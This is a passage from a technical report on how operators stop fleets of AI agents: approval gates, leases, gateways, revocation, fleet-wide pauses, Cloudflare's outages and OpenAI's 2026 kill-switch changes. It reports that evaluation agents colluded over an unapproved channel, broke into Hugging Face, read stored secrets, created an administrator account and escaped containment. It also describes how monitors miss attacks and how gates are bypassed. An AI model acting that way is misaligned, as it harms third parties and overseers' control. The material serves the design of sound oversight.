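The preprint gives a structural reason for this. If actions run in parallel and an approval check suspends only its own branch, a system has three options. It can run consequential actions one at a time, let some through during the pause, or make each action wait for permission from a component that the scheduler doesn't control. A framework could include such a component, but the researcher built one as a separate program called SoundGate.

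Before a tool acts, a short piece of code around it sends SoundGate the run's name, a key that identifies the action, and whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then applies these rules in order:

1. If the operator has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the same action in this run has already gone ahead, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
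5. Otherwise, release it.

The tool acts only after the gate releases the action. A leftover thread can keep computing after a cancellation, but it can't send its refund without that release. Lookups don't go through the gate, so the rest of the agent's work continues while one action waits.

The duplicate rule works only if each refund in a run has its own key and every retry reuses that key. If the shop uses the order number as the key, a customer with two damaged parcels in one order gets only one refund when the same run handles both. If the harness makes a new key for every attempt, SoundGate can't detect a repeat, and the customer may receive the same refund twice.

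With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked. SoundGate also blocked every failure the probes had found in the six frameworks, and it worked on Temporal.

Mathematical proofs cover a simplified model of the gate's logic, for any number of runs and actions. An exhaustive search of about 75 million states in a small version found no violations. To connect the model to the real program, the researcher ran the same 12 million random operations through both, and the results always matched. Another test tried the possible orderings of two competing threads in the real code. The preprint does not claim a proof of the running program. The work uncovered two bugs, one of which could have released the same action twice.

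SoundGate added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each write in a trial on 20 retail tasks, which took 30 to 40 seconds each. Approval was automatic, so the delay doesn't include time for human review. All 20 writes went through. Task outcomes with and without the gate differed in eight cases, three of which were better with the gate, and the researcher attributes the differences to randomness in the models. Twenty tasks are too few to rule out a small loss of quality.

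Saving each decision to disk before responding slows the gate to roughly 10 milliseconds per decision, but preserves its record of cancelled runs through a crash. In that mode, the gate handled 124 actions a second from a single connection, and the whole refund fleet needs about 17. The gate is fail-closed, so if it goes down, no agent can pay a refund until it is back up.

### Complete mediation in practice

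These results hold only under complete mediation, which means that every tool call must pass through the gate. The wrapper around each tool is only 22 lines of Python, but finding all the tools is harder. If someone forgets a tool, its actions will bypass the gate, and the gate's record would still show no failures because those actions would be missing from it.

The researcher's stronger arrangement uses the operating system to block the tools' network traffic to anything except the gate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool to the gate, the tool fails with an error the first time it tries to reach the outside, so the developer finds out. The tools can also no longer reach the payment service directly, so something beyond the gate, such as the shop's payment proxy, has to send the refunds that the gate releases.

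An agent can still affect outside systems after its network access is blocked. For example, if a nightly program pays all the refunds listed in a shared file, an agent that can write to the file can cause payments without opening a network connection. The researcher tested extra operating-system rules that block unapproved file writes and messages between local programs, but an operator has to set them up for each tool.

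Models can also request tools that do not exist. In the preprint's tests, Llama did so in 117 of 1,000 runs. A harness should refuse unknown tool names, because passing them to a general-purpose program, such as a command line, creates an undeclared route around the gate.

### A refund that has already gone to the bank

Even complete mediation can't recall an action that the gate has released. Suppose refund-214 pays a customer who is owed nothing.

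| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | The gate releases the refund, and the proxy sends it |
| 12:00:01 | The payment service checks the credential and instructs the bank |
| 12:00:02 | The shop cancels the run, revokes the token and kills the agent's process |
| 12:00:03 | The payment service sends a confirmation, which the dead agent never receives |

In this example, the refund passes its commit point at 12:00:01, when the payment service instructs the bank. If the shop issued any of the seven kinds of stop a second later, it would not recover the money. The shop's records are incomplete because the agent's log shows a request with no result. Before restarting the agent, the shop has to ask the payment service whether the refund went through.

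If the shop had revoked the credential half a second after the release, the payment service would have refused the refund, provided that it checks for revoked credentials on every request. Killing the agent's process at that point would not have stopped the refund, because the agent had already sent the request.

An agent that makes two refunds a minute, each taking two seconds to process, has a refund in flight for four seconds of every minute. A stop order sent at a random moment therefore has about a 1 in 15 chance of arriving during a refund. Across 500 such agents, about 33 refunds, worth 670 dollars in total, would be in flight at any moment. The shop should measure its time to stop by when the payment service books the last refund, because the harness may report "cancelled" earlier.

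The shop can delay the commit point. If the payment service holds each refund for 30 minutes before instructing the bank, and its tool can withdraw a waiting refund, the shop has half an hour to catch a mistake. If the eligibility test were reversed, the shop could still withdraw up to 30,000 wrong refunds, worth $600,000. The drawback is that every customer waits half an hour longer for their money.

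Some actions have more than one commit point. A card payment often begins with an authorisation, which reserves the customer's money, and ends with a capture, which takes it. SoundGate treats these as two actions. If the shop approves the authorisation and then stops the agent before the capture, the customer keeps the money but can't spend it until the reservation ends. The preprint advises operators to require approval at the step they can't reverse, which here is the capture.

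## How a pause reaches every agent in a fleet

To halt refund-214, the shop has to get one order to one program. But if someone reverses the eligibility test in the shared instructions, the shop has to halt all 500 agents. If the order reaches only 490, the other ten keep paying out 400 dollars a minute. Operators build fleet-wide stops in five main ways, which differ most in what happens when a message fails to arrive.

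### A pushed order

The most direct design sends a message to every agent.

1. An operator enters the order in the control plane and chooses which agents it covers.
2. The control plane looks up those agents and sends each one a signed message.
3. The agent's harness verifies the signature, stops making tool calls and saves the agent's state.
4. The harness returns a receipt, and the control plane resends the order to any agent that has not answered.

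Without the signature, an outsider could shut down the shop's refunds by forging a pause order. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of interruptibility, warns that an agent may obey a stop command without verifying who sent it or whether that person has the right to intervene.

Suppose delivery takes one second and the longest action that the harness can't interrupt takes two. Every agent that receives the pause order then stops within three seconds, but there is no time limit for an agent that doesn't receive it. If a network fault splits the fleet, agents cut off from the operator keep paying refunds, and the operator sees only that their receipts for the order are missing. The pause works only if the harness enforces it, regardless of what the model does. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), a preprint that tested six agent frameworks, found that even a working harness may let through actions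 that run in parallel with a pause.

### A flag that agents poll

Agents can also fetch the order themselves.

1. The operator changes a shared setting, the flag, from "run" to "pause".
2. Each harness reads the flag at a fixed interval, such as every 30 seconds, and once before it starts any work.
3. A harness that reads "pause" saves the agent's state and makes no more tool calls, but keeps reading the flag.
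4. When the operator sets the flag back to "run", agents resume at their next reading.

As long as the agents can reach the flag, the time to stop has a bound:

$$T_{\text{stop}} \le P + D + A,$$

where *P* is the polling interval, *D* is the delay before a new value reaches the agent, and *A* is the longest action that the harness can't interrupt. With values of 30, 1 and 2 seconds, the refund fleet stops within 33 seconds and pays at most 550 wrong refunds, worth $11,000. Polling every second would cut the bound to four seconds but raise the load from about 17 readings a second to 500.

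The operator doesn't need a complete list of agents, because any harness that reads the flag will obey it. An agent that was offline when the operator set the flag will also read it when it reconnects. The pause doesn't reach programs that never read the flag.

During a network split, there is no limit on how long an agent can keep working after a pause unless the harness has a rule for failed readings of the pause state. If the harness relies on the last value it read, an agent that has lost contact keeps working until the split ends. If the harness stops the agent after one failed reading, every brief fault idles part of the fleet. A harness that tolerates failed readings for five minutes and then stops the agent is in effect using a five-minute lease.

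### Leases that expire

A lease is a permission that ends unless someone renews it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) cites a 1989 paper by Cary Gray and David Cheriton, who used leases to keep copies of files consistent across computers. Leases could work as follows in the refund fleet.

1. The control plane gives each agent a signed permission that is valid for five minutes.
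2. The harness asks for a new one every minute.
3. The payment proxy compares the expiry time with its own clock before it sends each refund.
4. To stop the fleet, the operator tells the control plane to refuse renewals, and refunds end as the leases run out.

The bound is

$$T_{\text{stop}} \le L + \varepsilon + A,$$

where *L* is the lease length and *ε* is the clock error. If the proxy's clock runs ten seconds slow, the proxy accepts each lease for ten seconds too long.

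The bound holds even if the network splits, because no message has to reach the agent. The agent does not have to cooperate either, as long as the proxy enforces the expiry time. However, a pause can take as long as the lease to take effect. If clock error and the last action are negligible, a five-minute lease lets through up to 5,000 wrong refunds, worth $100,000, and a 30-minute lease lets through up to 30,000, worth $600,000.

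A short lease also creates work, since the control plane has to issue 500 renewals a minute. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which examines agents that work across organisations, considers short-lived credentials a poor fit for long-running agents for this reason. But it points out that without a central provider in contact with everyone who might check a credential, nobody can reliably announce that it is no longer valid. In that case, letting the credential expire may be the only working way to stop an agent.

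Leases can extend to sub-agents. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes giving sub-agents credentials that lapse when the parent agent stops sending a regular signal. A service can verify such a credential with a stored key and its own clock, without contacting the control plane.

### A gateway through which all actions pass

The shop can leave the agents running and block their actions instead.

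1. The shop sends all consequential tool calls through a gateway and blocks every other route.
2. The gateway looks up the status of the agent and the fleet before it releases each call.
3. The operator changes the fleet's status to "paused".
4. The gateway refuses or holds each new call, while the agents can still read claims and prepare decisions.

SoundGate, the program described in the previous section, does this for a cancelled run without needing the agents to cooperate. Stopping takes as long as the new status needs to reach the gateway, plus the time the payment service needs to finish calls the gateway has already released. An agent that loses contact with the gateway can't act.

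Large fleets, however, need several gateways, and each one may store permissions locally. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested what happens when some gateways miss an update. They set up two relay programs, each of which passed revocations to four gateways, and blocked the connection between one relay and its gateways. When an identity server sent a revocation, both relays confirmed it and saved it to disk. The four disconnected gateways still allowed all 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total, and each of those calls changed a file or a database. The result was the same in 30 repetitions, and in 30 more on a separate set of machines. The 49.8% share of calls allowed depends on how the researchers divided the calls, so it does not estimate how often revocation fails in practice.

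The identity server's records showed the notice as delivered throughout. Polling would not have fixed the fault, because the server had marked the notice as delivered and no longer held it for collection.

Liu and colleagues divide a revocation into six stages:

- The issuer records it.
- The sender queues a notice.
- The receiver acknowledges the notice.
- The receiver stores the notice.
- Every gateway enforces the revocation and returns a receipt.
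- Nobody observes a further effect during a set period.

They argue that the first four can't establish that a fleet has stopped. Two fleets can have identical records up to the point of storage when one has stopped and the other is still acting, so software that reads only those records can't distinguish them. They also compared rules for declaring a revocation complete on eight test cases, only one of which was complete. Treating storage as completion produced seven false reports. Waiting for every gateway's receipt still produced five, for example where an effect had occurred anyway.

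A further test used a live GPT-4.1-mini agent that could react to refusals. When the revocation reached the gateways, they refused all 31 of the agent's later calls. When it did not reach them, the agent made 344 calls, which had 145 effects. The agent completed only 4 of 60 task runs, so the test measured what it could still change rather than how well it did its tasks.

A second, independent route to the gateways helps when updates are suppressed. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,000 gateways with updates to 20% of them suppressed. Gateways with the second route wrongly allowed 0.9 calls each on average, compared with about 51 for gateways that polled a log. With updates to half the gateways suppressed, the second route kept the average to 1.7, but it needed 9.5 messages per gateway, above the limit of 8.1 that the researchers had set in advance.

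### Revocation and cut-offs

An operator can also take away what the agents need in order to act.

1. The operator revokes the agents' tokens, and services refuse them from the next time they check.
2. A network rule blocks traffic from the agents' machines to the payment service.
3. The operator turns off automatic restarts, then shuts down the machines.

None of this requires cooperation from the agents or their harness, but it does depend on the token issuer, the services and the cloud provider. A service that stores approvals for a minute may accept a revoked token for that long. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) calculates that a 60-second delay permits about 6,000 unauthorised calls, or about 100 a second. A refund agent that makes two payments a minute would make only two in that time. If a network split cuts the operator off from the cloud provider, all three steps may be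 impossible even though the agents can still reach the payment service.

Cancelling a task, revoking its token and ending its process may not stop work that has already moved elsewhere. In an example from Zhu and Wang, a task leaves a message in a queue and a reservation with an outside provider. The operator receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the token and sees the process end. A remote worker then picks up the message and completes the reservation.

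Their remedy is a fence, a rule at the service that rejects anything started under the old authority. The shop could number its authorisations, put the number 7 on every refund request, and move to 8 when it stops the fleet. The payment service would then reject any request numbered 7, even one that left a queue an hour later. In the researchers' scripted tests, which used no real provider, two runs that relied only on cancellation and one that retired the authority without a fence all accepted a late effect. Two runs with a fence rejected it, as did one after a restart and one with an outdated process.

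The table compares the five designs.

| Design | Who must cooperate | Time to stop | When the network splits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed order | The harness | Delivery delay plus longest uninterruptible action | Agents without the order keep working | Unlisted agents and broken harnesses |
| Polled flag | The harness | Polling interval plus delivery delay plus longest uninterruptible action | The harness keeps its last value or stops, depending on its rule | Programs that don't read the flag |
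| Lease | Whatever enforces the expiry time | Lease length plus clock error plus longest uninterruptible action | Agents stop when their leases run out | Services that don't check leases |
| Gateway | The gateways, and a network that forces traffic through them | Time to update every gateway plus calls already released | Agents cut off from a gateway stop, but a gateway cut off from the control plane may use old permissions | Routes around the gateway |
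| Revocation and cut-offs | The token issuer, services and cloud provider | Age of stored approvals, or time to apply the cut-off, plus calls already sent | The operator may be unable to act while agents continue | Copied keys, other machines and queued work |

Combining pushed pause orders with expiring leases helps because the two fail in different ways. If a pushed order reaches 490 of 500 refund agents in three seconds, the other ten stop when their five-minute leases expire. Those ten can pay at most 100 wrong refunds, worth $2,000, compared with 5,000 refunds if the shop relied on leases alone.

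### Which agents the order covers

Halting the whole fleet when only part of it is at fault also stops agents that are working correctly. If the control plane records each agent's identity, model, instruction version and customers, an operator can stop one agent, every agent with a faulty version, all work for one customer, or everything. Suppose version 42 of the shop's instructions contains the reversed eligibility test, and only 100 agents have it. Stopping that version leaves the other 400 agents paying correct refunds. If nobody knows yet which version is at fault, the shop has to stop all the agents and narrow the order later.

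*Optional Traps* (2026) tested a gateway that could revoke each agent's access separately, using a group of attacking agents and one legitimate agent. It reports that the gateway revoked three agents' access when each first used a decoy credential, 39 to 59 seconds after receiving it. The gateway then refused their 58 later requests while other agents kept their access. In another run, the legitimate agent used the decoy even though its prompt contained the correct key. The gateway revoked that agent's access too, but the mistake didn't stop any other agent because the revocation covered only one.

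A pause also has to survive restarts. The harness in Anthropic's hosted service, for example, can resume a task after a crash, but the crash erases a pause stored only in the harness's memory. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a registry that marks each agent as registered, active, suspended or retired. The shop can store "suspended" in such a registry, have each harness read it before doing any work, and have the launch gate refuse suspended agents. Keeping "suspended" separate from "retired" also preserves the records a paused agent needs to resume.

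For child agents, the simplest rule is to revoke everything that derives from the parent's authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal kill switch in which revoking one authority invalidates the credentials of all sub-agents below it. Zhu and Wang explain why this rule can stop too much work. Suppose the refund and delivery departments share an agent that checks addresses. Stopping refunds should not stop deliveries, but if the shared agent keeps running, it may also finish refund work. Zhu and Wang's protocol lets the agent continue a piece of work only if the delivery department's authority is enough on its own to permit it. The agent has to switch to that authority in a single step, without widening what the work is allowed to do.

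Unlisted agents are harder to pause. A pushed pause order can't reach a sub-agent that never passed the launch gate, but a gateway or lease check will stop it if it needs the shop's proxy to pay anyone. A sub-agent with its own copy of the payment key can avoid the proxy, so the shop has to replace the key at the payment service.

The operator may also be unable to tell whether a remote service still holds unfinished work, so Zhu and Wang allow three results: stopped, not stopped and indeterminate. A timeout or a missing answer counts as indeterminate. They prove that no observer can resolve this uncertainty when a service provides no information and no way to block late work, because a service with a delayed payment pending looks the same from outside as an empty one. The shop's status screen should therefore be able to show "497 stopped, 3 unknown".

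### Leases and the last good configuration

Leases conflict with a common reliability practice, which Amazon calls static stability, of designing systems so that work already under way continues when the control plane fails. AWS's article *Static stability using Availability Zones* recommends this design because control planes have more components than the systems they manage and so fail more often. A running machine keeps the information it needs to send traffic, although it may miss additions, changes and deletions until the control plane recovers.

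Agents that keep their last good configuration during a control-plane outage will not receive a stop order. If that configuration permits refunds, the refund agents will keep paying them throughout the outage. With leases, the agents stop once the leases expire, even though in most outages nothing is wrong with them.

The cost depends on how long outages last. Suppose they last ten minutes on average and follow an exponential distribution, which means that an outage can be expected to last another ten minutes however long it has already gone on. If agents renew every minute, a five-minute lease has 4.5 minutes left on average when an outage starts, and a 30-minute lease has 29.5. The fleet's average idle time per outage is the chance that the outage outlasts the lease, multiplied by the ten further minutes it then lasts:

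$$10 \times e^{-4.5/10} \approx 6.4 \text{ minutes}, \qquad 10 \times e^{-29.5/10} \approx 0.5 \text{ minutes}.$$

About 64% of outages idle the fleet with the short lease, compared with 5% with the long one. If the control plane works 99.9% of the time, the shop has about four outages a month, which stop refunds for a total of about 28 minutes with the short lease and two minutes with the long one.

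For this shop, the short lease is still the better choice. It delays about 5,900 more refunds per outage, which adds around $290 in lost goodwill if each delay costs 5 cents. In an emergency where only the leases work, the short lease prevents up to 25,000 wrong refunds, worth $500,000. It therefore pays for itself if at least one such emergency occurs for every 1,700 outages. The ambulance dispatcher from the earlier example would choose differently, because people could die if its agents were idle for six minutes.

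Suppose 800 of the shop's 1,000 refunds a minute are store credit, which it can cancel until the customer spends it, and 200 are bank payments, which it can't recover. The shop could give each agent two leases of different lengths, one for each type of refund.

| Leases | Bank payments let through after a stop | Refunds delayed per average outage |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes for everything | Up to 1,000 | About 6,400 |
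| 30 minutes for everything | Up to 6,000 | About 520 |
| Five minutes for bank payments, 30 for store credit | Up to 1,000 | About 1,700 |

The split keeps the stricter limit on lost money and avoids almost three-quarters of the delays. However, it leaves up to 24,000 wrong store credits for staff to cancel, and customers will already have spent some of them. Permission to read orders can have a much longer lease, so agents can keep preparing refunds during an outage and clear the backlog faster afterwards.

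AWS's *Static stability*, a guide to isolating faults, also recommends recovery methods that need as few changes as possible and don't depend on a control plane. This advice favours leases, because letting a lease run out requires no change. Creating a firewall rule or deleting 500 machines requires a working control plane, which may be far from the agents. According to AWS re:Post, Amazon's support site, the control planes for numerous global AWS services are in northern Virginia.

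### Cloudflare's two outages

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors. It had two outages in late 2025, both caused by changes that reached the whole network within seconds or minutes, and one of those changes was a kill switch.

*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes how a change to database permissions put duplicate entries into a file that the network uses to recognise bots. The file normally listed about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past the software's limit of 200, and the software crashed when it read the file. A new file went out every five minutes, and for a while some were good and some were bad, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed, and engineers first suspected an attack.

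According to Prince's timeline, the main disruption lasted from 11:28 to 14:30 UTC, just over three hours, and full recovery came at 17:06. Cloudflare later gave the length of the outage as about two hours and ten minutes. The control panel's login page relied on a Cloudflare product that was also down, so most customers who weren't already logged in couldn't reach the panel to change their settings. Prince promised more global kill switches, among other remedies.

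On 5 December, Cloudflare was increasing the amount of data its firewall could inspect to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. An internal testing tool could not handle the new size, so engineers turned off the tool's rules with an existing kill switch. Cloudflare (2025) reports that staff had used the switch several times before and followed the standard procedure, but had never applied it to a rule with the action "execute", which runs another set of rules. The software correctly skipped the rule, but because of an error that had been in the code for years, a later line tried to read the results the rule would have produced and failed.

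The change spread within seconds. It affected customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software who used a particular set of firewall rules. Those customers accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic, and almost every request to their sites returned an error.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | The change goes out, and errors begin |
| 08:48 | The change has reached the whole network |
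| 08:50 | Automatic alerts lead Cloudflare to declare an incident |
| 09:11 | Engineers reverse the change |
| 09:12 | The reversal has reached the whole network |

Distribution took about a minute in each direction. Of the remaining 23 minutes, 21 passed between the declaration and the reversal, so faster distribution would have saved very little time. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), an independent commentary, describes the outage as harm caused by a system designed to improve reliability.

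A refund fleet could have the same kind of hidden fault. If the shop has only paused agents between refunds, it doesn't know what happens when it pauses one that is waiting for a sub-agent's result. The pause may work, but the code that resumes the agent may fail because the result is missing. Drills therefore have to cover each kind of agent in each state it can be in.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out a plan named "Fail Small" with three main parts. Configuration changes would go out in stages, as software updates already did. Teams would review how each system behaves when something it depends on fails. The company would improve emergency access, because its security systems had kept staff from tools they needed in two outages.

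On 1 May 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had finished the work. A new system, Snapstone, releases configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if monitoring shows a problem. If a server can't read a new configuration, it uses the last good one where possible. If there is none, it fails open or closed, depending on what was chosen for that product. The company also built backup access to 18 important services and tested it on 7 April in a drill with more than 200 staff. Cloudflare believes these changes would have prevented both outages.

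Falling back to the last good configuration works for a damaged list of bot features, but not for a damaged stop order. A refund agent that returned to its previous settings would keep paying refunds. Its harness should instead pause the agent whenever it receives a correctly signed order that it can't interpret.

### Gradual rollout when every minute counts

After December, Cloudflare moved most configuration changes to gradual release. Suppose the refund shop released a stop order the same way, stopping 5 agents, then 50, then 200 and finally all 500, and watching for two minutes between steps. The agents still running would pay about 5,000 wrong refunds, worth $100,000, in those six minutes.

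The shop can avoid most of this problem by releasing the code that pauses agents separately from the order to use it. The code can go out slowly, weeks before anyone needs it, and the order can then go to the whole fleet at once. Separating the two would not have been enough at Cloudflare, where the faulty code was years old and had worked in every previous use. The shop also has to use the switch regularly on a few agents of each kind, so that an emergency is never the first time the switch handles a particular case.

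The shop could also test the switch briefly during the emergency. If it pauses five agents and waits ten seconds to see whether they halt cleanly, the other 495 pay about 165 wrong refunds in the meantime, worth $3,300. That is cheap protection against a faulty switch. The test makes less sense when a single action could be disastrous, such as deleting customer records.

The shop also needs to be able to lift the pause without relying on the agents it has stopped. In November, Cloudflare's customers couldn't log in because the login page depended on the failing network. An operator would have the same problem if its staff signed in through a service run by the paused agents.

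### Products in 2026

Several products now include some form of agent kill switch, but vendors often don't state the conditions that determine how long a stop takes. NVIDIA has published a hardware design, Sentry, that monitors agents from outside the computer they run on. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports NVIDIA's claim that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary. That claim doesn't cover an agent that pays wrong refunds through a tool it is permitted to use, and the figure doesn't include the time an operator's order would take to reach 500 agents.

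Microsoft's Entra Agent ID lets a sponsor disable an agent's identity. Disabling it is a form of revocation, so its speed depends on how soon each service checks the identity again. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, has an experimental feature that sends signed notices when a session ends. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, this feature delivered the notices correctly. The failures came from the connection between the relay and the gateways, which an operator has to build and monitor separately.

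Many products also use common protocols to connect agents with tools and with each other. Zhu and Wang note that two of these, the Model Context Protocol and A2A, treat cancellation as a request that the other side tries to carry out. A buyer comparing products should therefore ask each vendor for the time from the pause order to the last side effect, measured with one gateway cut off from the control plane.

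## Who decides to stop, and how fast

The times to stop worked out so far all begin when someone gives the order. Before that, a person or a program has to notice the fault and decide that it justifies a stop. Suppose the refund shop's staff notice the reversed eligibility test after 30 minutes, discuss it for 20, and then set the polled flag, which halts every agent within 33 seconds. At 20,000 dollars a minute, the loss is

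$$\underbrace{600{,}000}_{\text{detection}} + \underbrace{400{,}000}_{\text{decision}} + \underbrace{11{,}000}_{\text{execution}} = 1{,}011{,}000 \text{ dollars}.$$

A pushed order that stops the agents in three seconds would save 10,000 dollars. Deciding one minute sooner would save 20,000.

### OpenAI's response in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack computer systems. Agents in the test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages over an unapproved channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR did not examine how OpenAI responded, so the dates below come from OpenAI's own technical report.

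| Date (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags unusual network activity. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have compromised an internal server and take it offline |
| 7 July | The cyber evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
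| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the active ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Staff find the link to Hugging Face and block the evaluation from running |
| 23 July | Staff report that all workloads using the model family have shut down |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it |
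| 29 July | Staff find one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the family still running and shut it down |

The first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's internal data came at 04:38 on 11 July, about 199 hours before the alert. After the alert, staff took 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the runs, and at most another 30 hours to block new ones. Detection took at least about 85% of the time from the leak to the block on new runs.

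A faster kill switch would not have protected Hugging Face, because the attack had ended six days before the alert. Later activity inside OpenAI's own systems set off that alert. Many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Staff connected the agents to the attack three days later, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored.

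According to OpenAI's timeline, in the hours between the alert and the first stop, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and one agent created an administrator account.

On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, staff detected the activity and traced it to the right evaluation, but judged that it could continue. On 5 July they shut down the compromised server and revoked the agents' credentials, and two days later the evaluations resumed. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But stopping the agents in June might not have been enough, because staff might have restarted them then too.

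OpenAI was also slow to stop the whole model family once it tried. Staff reported the family shut down on 23 July, but one checkpoint kept running for another six days. OpenAI describes the checkpoint as low-traffic, which may be why nobody noticed. An operator with a complete list of running models could have checked the shutdown report against that list.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, sets out a new procedure:

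1. Automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions.
2. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring surfaces a concern.
3. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
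4. If those teams cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes the last step as a requirement, but OpenAI's own wording is weaker. The monitoring covers reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) and evaluations, when they involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It covers all tool use by Astra, a more capable model.

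The last step fails closed, so the work stops if the teams are still undecided after 30 minutes. It also leaves them less to decide. On 27 June, staff confirmed that the activity was real and then judged whether it was serious enough to stop. Under the August rule, a confirmed alert of the highest priority leads to a pause, and only proof of a false alarm prevents one. Had the rule applied to the alert of 19 July, staff would have paused the runs by 12:33, before the agents began reading the 956 secrets at about 14:43.

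Other parts of the procedure can still fail open. If the monitor misses the activity, nobody receives a page and the work continues. OpenAI claims that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, but METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. The monitoring also relies partly on the model's written reasoning, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that this reasoning is not always an accurate guide to the model's goals.

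A monitor can miss many attacks. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Anthropic tried its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of them all ten times and caught only eight every time. Anthropic had designed these attacks specially, so the detection rate for ordinary misbehaviour could be quite different.

Another gap arises when nobody answers a page. In August, OpenAI was still working on software to end an evaluation automatically if the paged staff did not respond. Until that software works, the agents keep running if nobody answers, although they pause if someone answers but decides late.

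The two 30-minute periods add up to an hour, in which the refund shop would lose 1.2 million dollars if all its refunds were wrong. OpenAI set these periods for research, and a fleet that moves money needs much shorter ones.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and it will not bill customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If the refund shop spends 10,000 dollars a day on running its models, similar monitoring would cost 730,000 dollars a year, which equals the loss from about 37 minutes of a fleet-wide fault.

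### From a page to an automatic stop

In September, an agent reached the internet from one of OpenAI's training environments and ran for two and a half hours (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*), well over the August procedure's one-hour target. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) dates the escape to 20 September and reports that the kill switch failed, which would mean that at least part of the delay came from carrying out the stop. OpenAI then paused training of its most powerful models.

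On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service for stopping research jobs within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene (OpenAI, *Control Room*). *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every job receives an identification number, and a job that runs agents also needs an approved safety case, a reasoned argument that the work is safe. Before the model produces any output, the software running it checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. A monitor can order a stop without waiting for a person, and Control Room then refuses the job's later requests. The 35-second delay comes from stored approvals, and OpenAI says it is working to reduce it to zero.

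Control Room is a gateway in front of the model, so it can cut off the model's output even if a researcher's own program ignores the stop. That program may keep running without new output, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out. A payment that an agent had already requested could still go through after the 35 seconds. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not disclosed how often it uses the system or how many false alerts have stopped work.

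Control Room also fails closed, so if it goes down, all requests to the models stop until it recovers. At the time of the announcement, this applied to research on OpenAI's most advanced models and was due to cover the rest within days, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

According to Axios, OpenAI's longer-term aim is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues." Some of its commercial products already have a form of this. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes monitors that automatically stop activity that may be unauthorized. In ChatGPT and the coding product Codex, the user may have to review the action before the task continues. When a customer's own software calls the model, the task simply stops. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including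 long-running tasks.

### Flags that do not stop the agent

Many agent frameworks can detect danger but have no rule for acting on it. In *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, Wang (2026) tested Reflexion, ReAct, Tree of Thoughts, AutoGen and LangChain. In these tests, the model writes a plan and then reviews it for problems. If the review raises a danger flag, the framework records the flag and carries out the plan anyway. Wang argues that this happens because developers added the reviews to improve the quality of the work and never intended them as a security control.

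In the main experiment, Wang inserted a harmful step into agents' plans and compared two settings. Both used the same review, but in one the framework only logged flags, while in the other any flag ended the run.

| Test | Attack succeeds when the flag is only logged | Attack succeeds when the flag ends the run |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed set of commercial and open models | 48.3% | 10.8% |
| Five commercial models, 50 tasks | 26.4–58.0% | 0–2.0% |
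| Five commercial models, 200 tasks | 58.0% | 5.3% |
| AgentDojo, an outside benchmark, three models | 56.2% | 15.4% |

Wang separates the probability that the review flags an attack, *p*<sub>d</sub>, from the probability that the framework then halts, *p*<sub>e</sub>. The paper claims that attacks succeed at a rate of at least 1 − *p*<sub>d</sub>*p*<sub>e</sub>. With no halts, that would be 100%, but the measured rate was 48.3%, so the bound can't be right. About half the attacks failed for other reasons. A formula that allows for this fits better:

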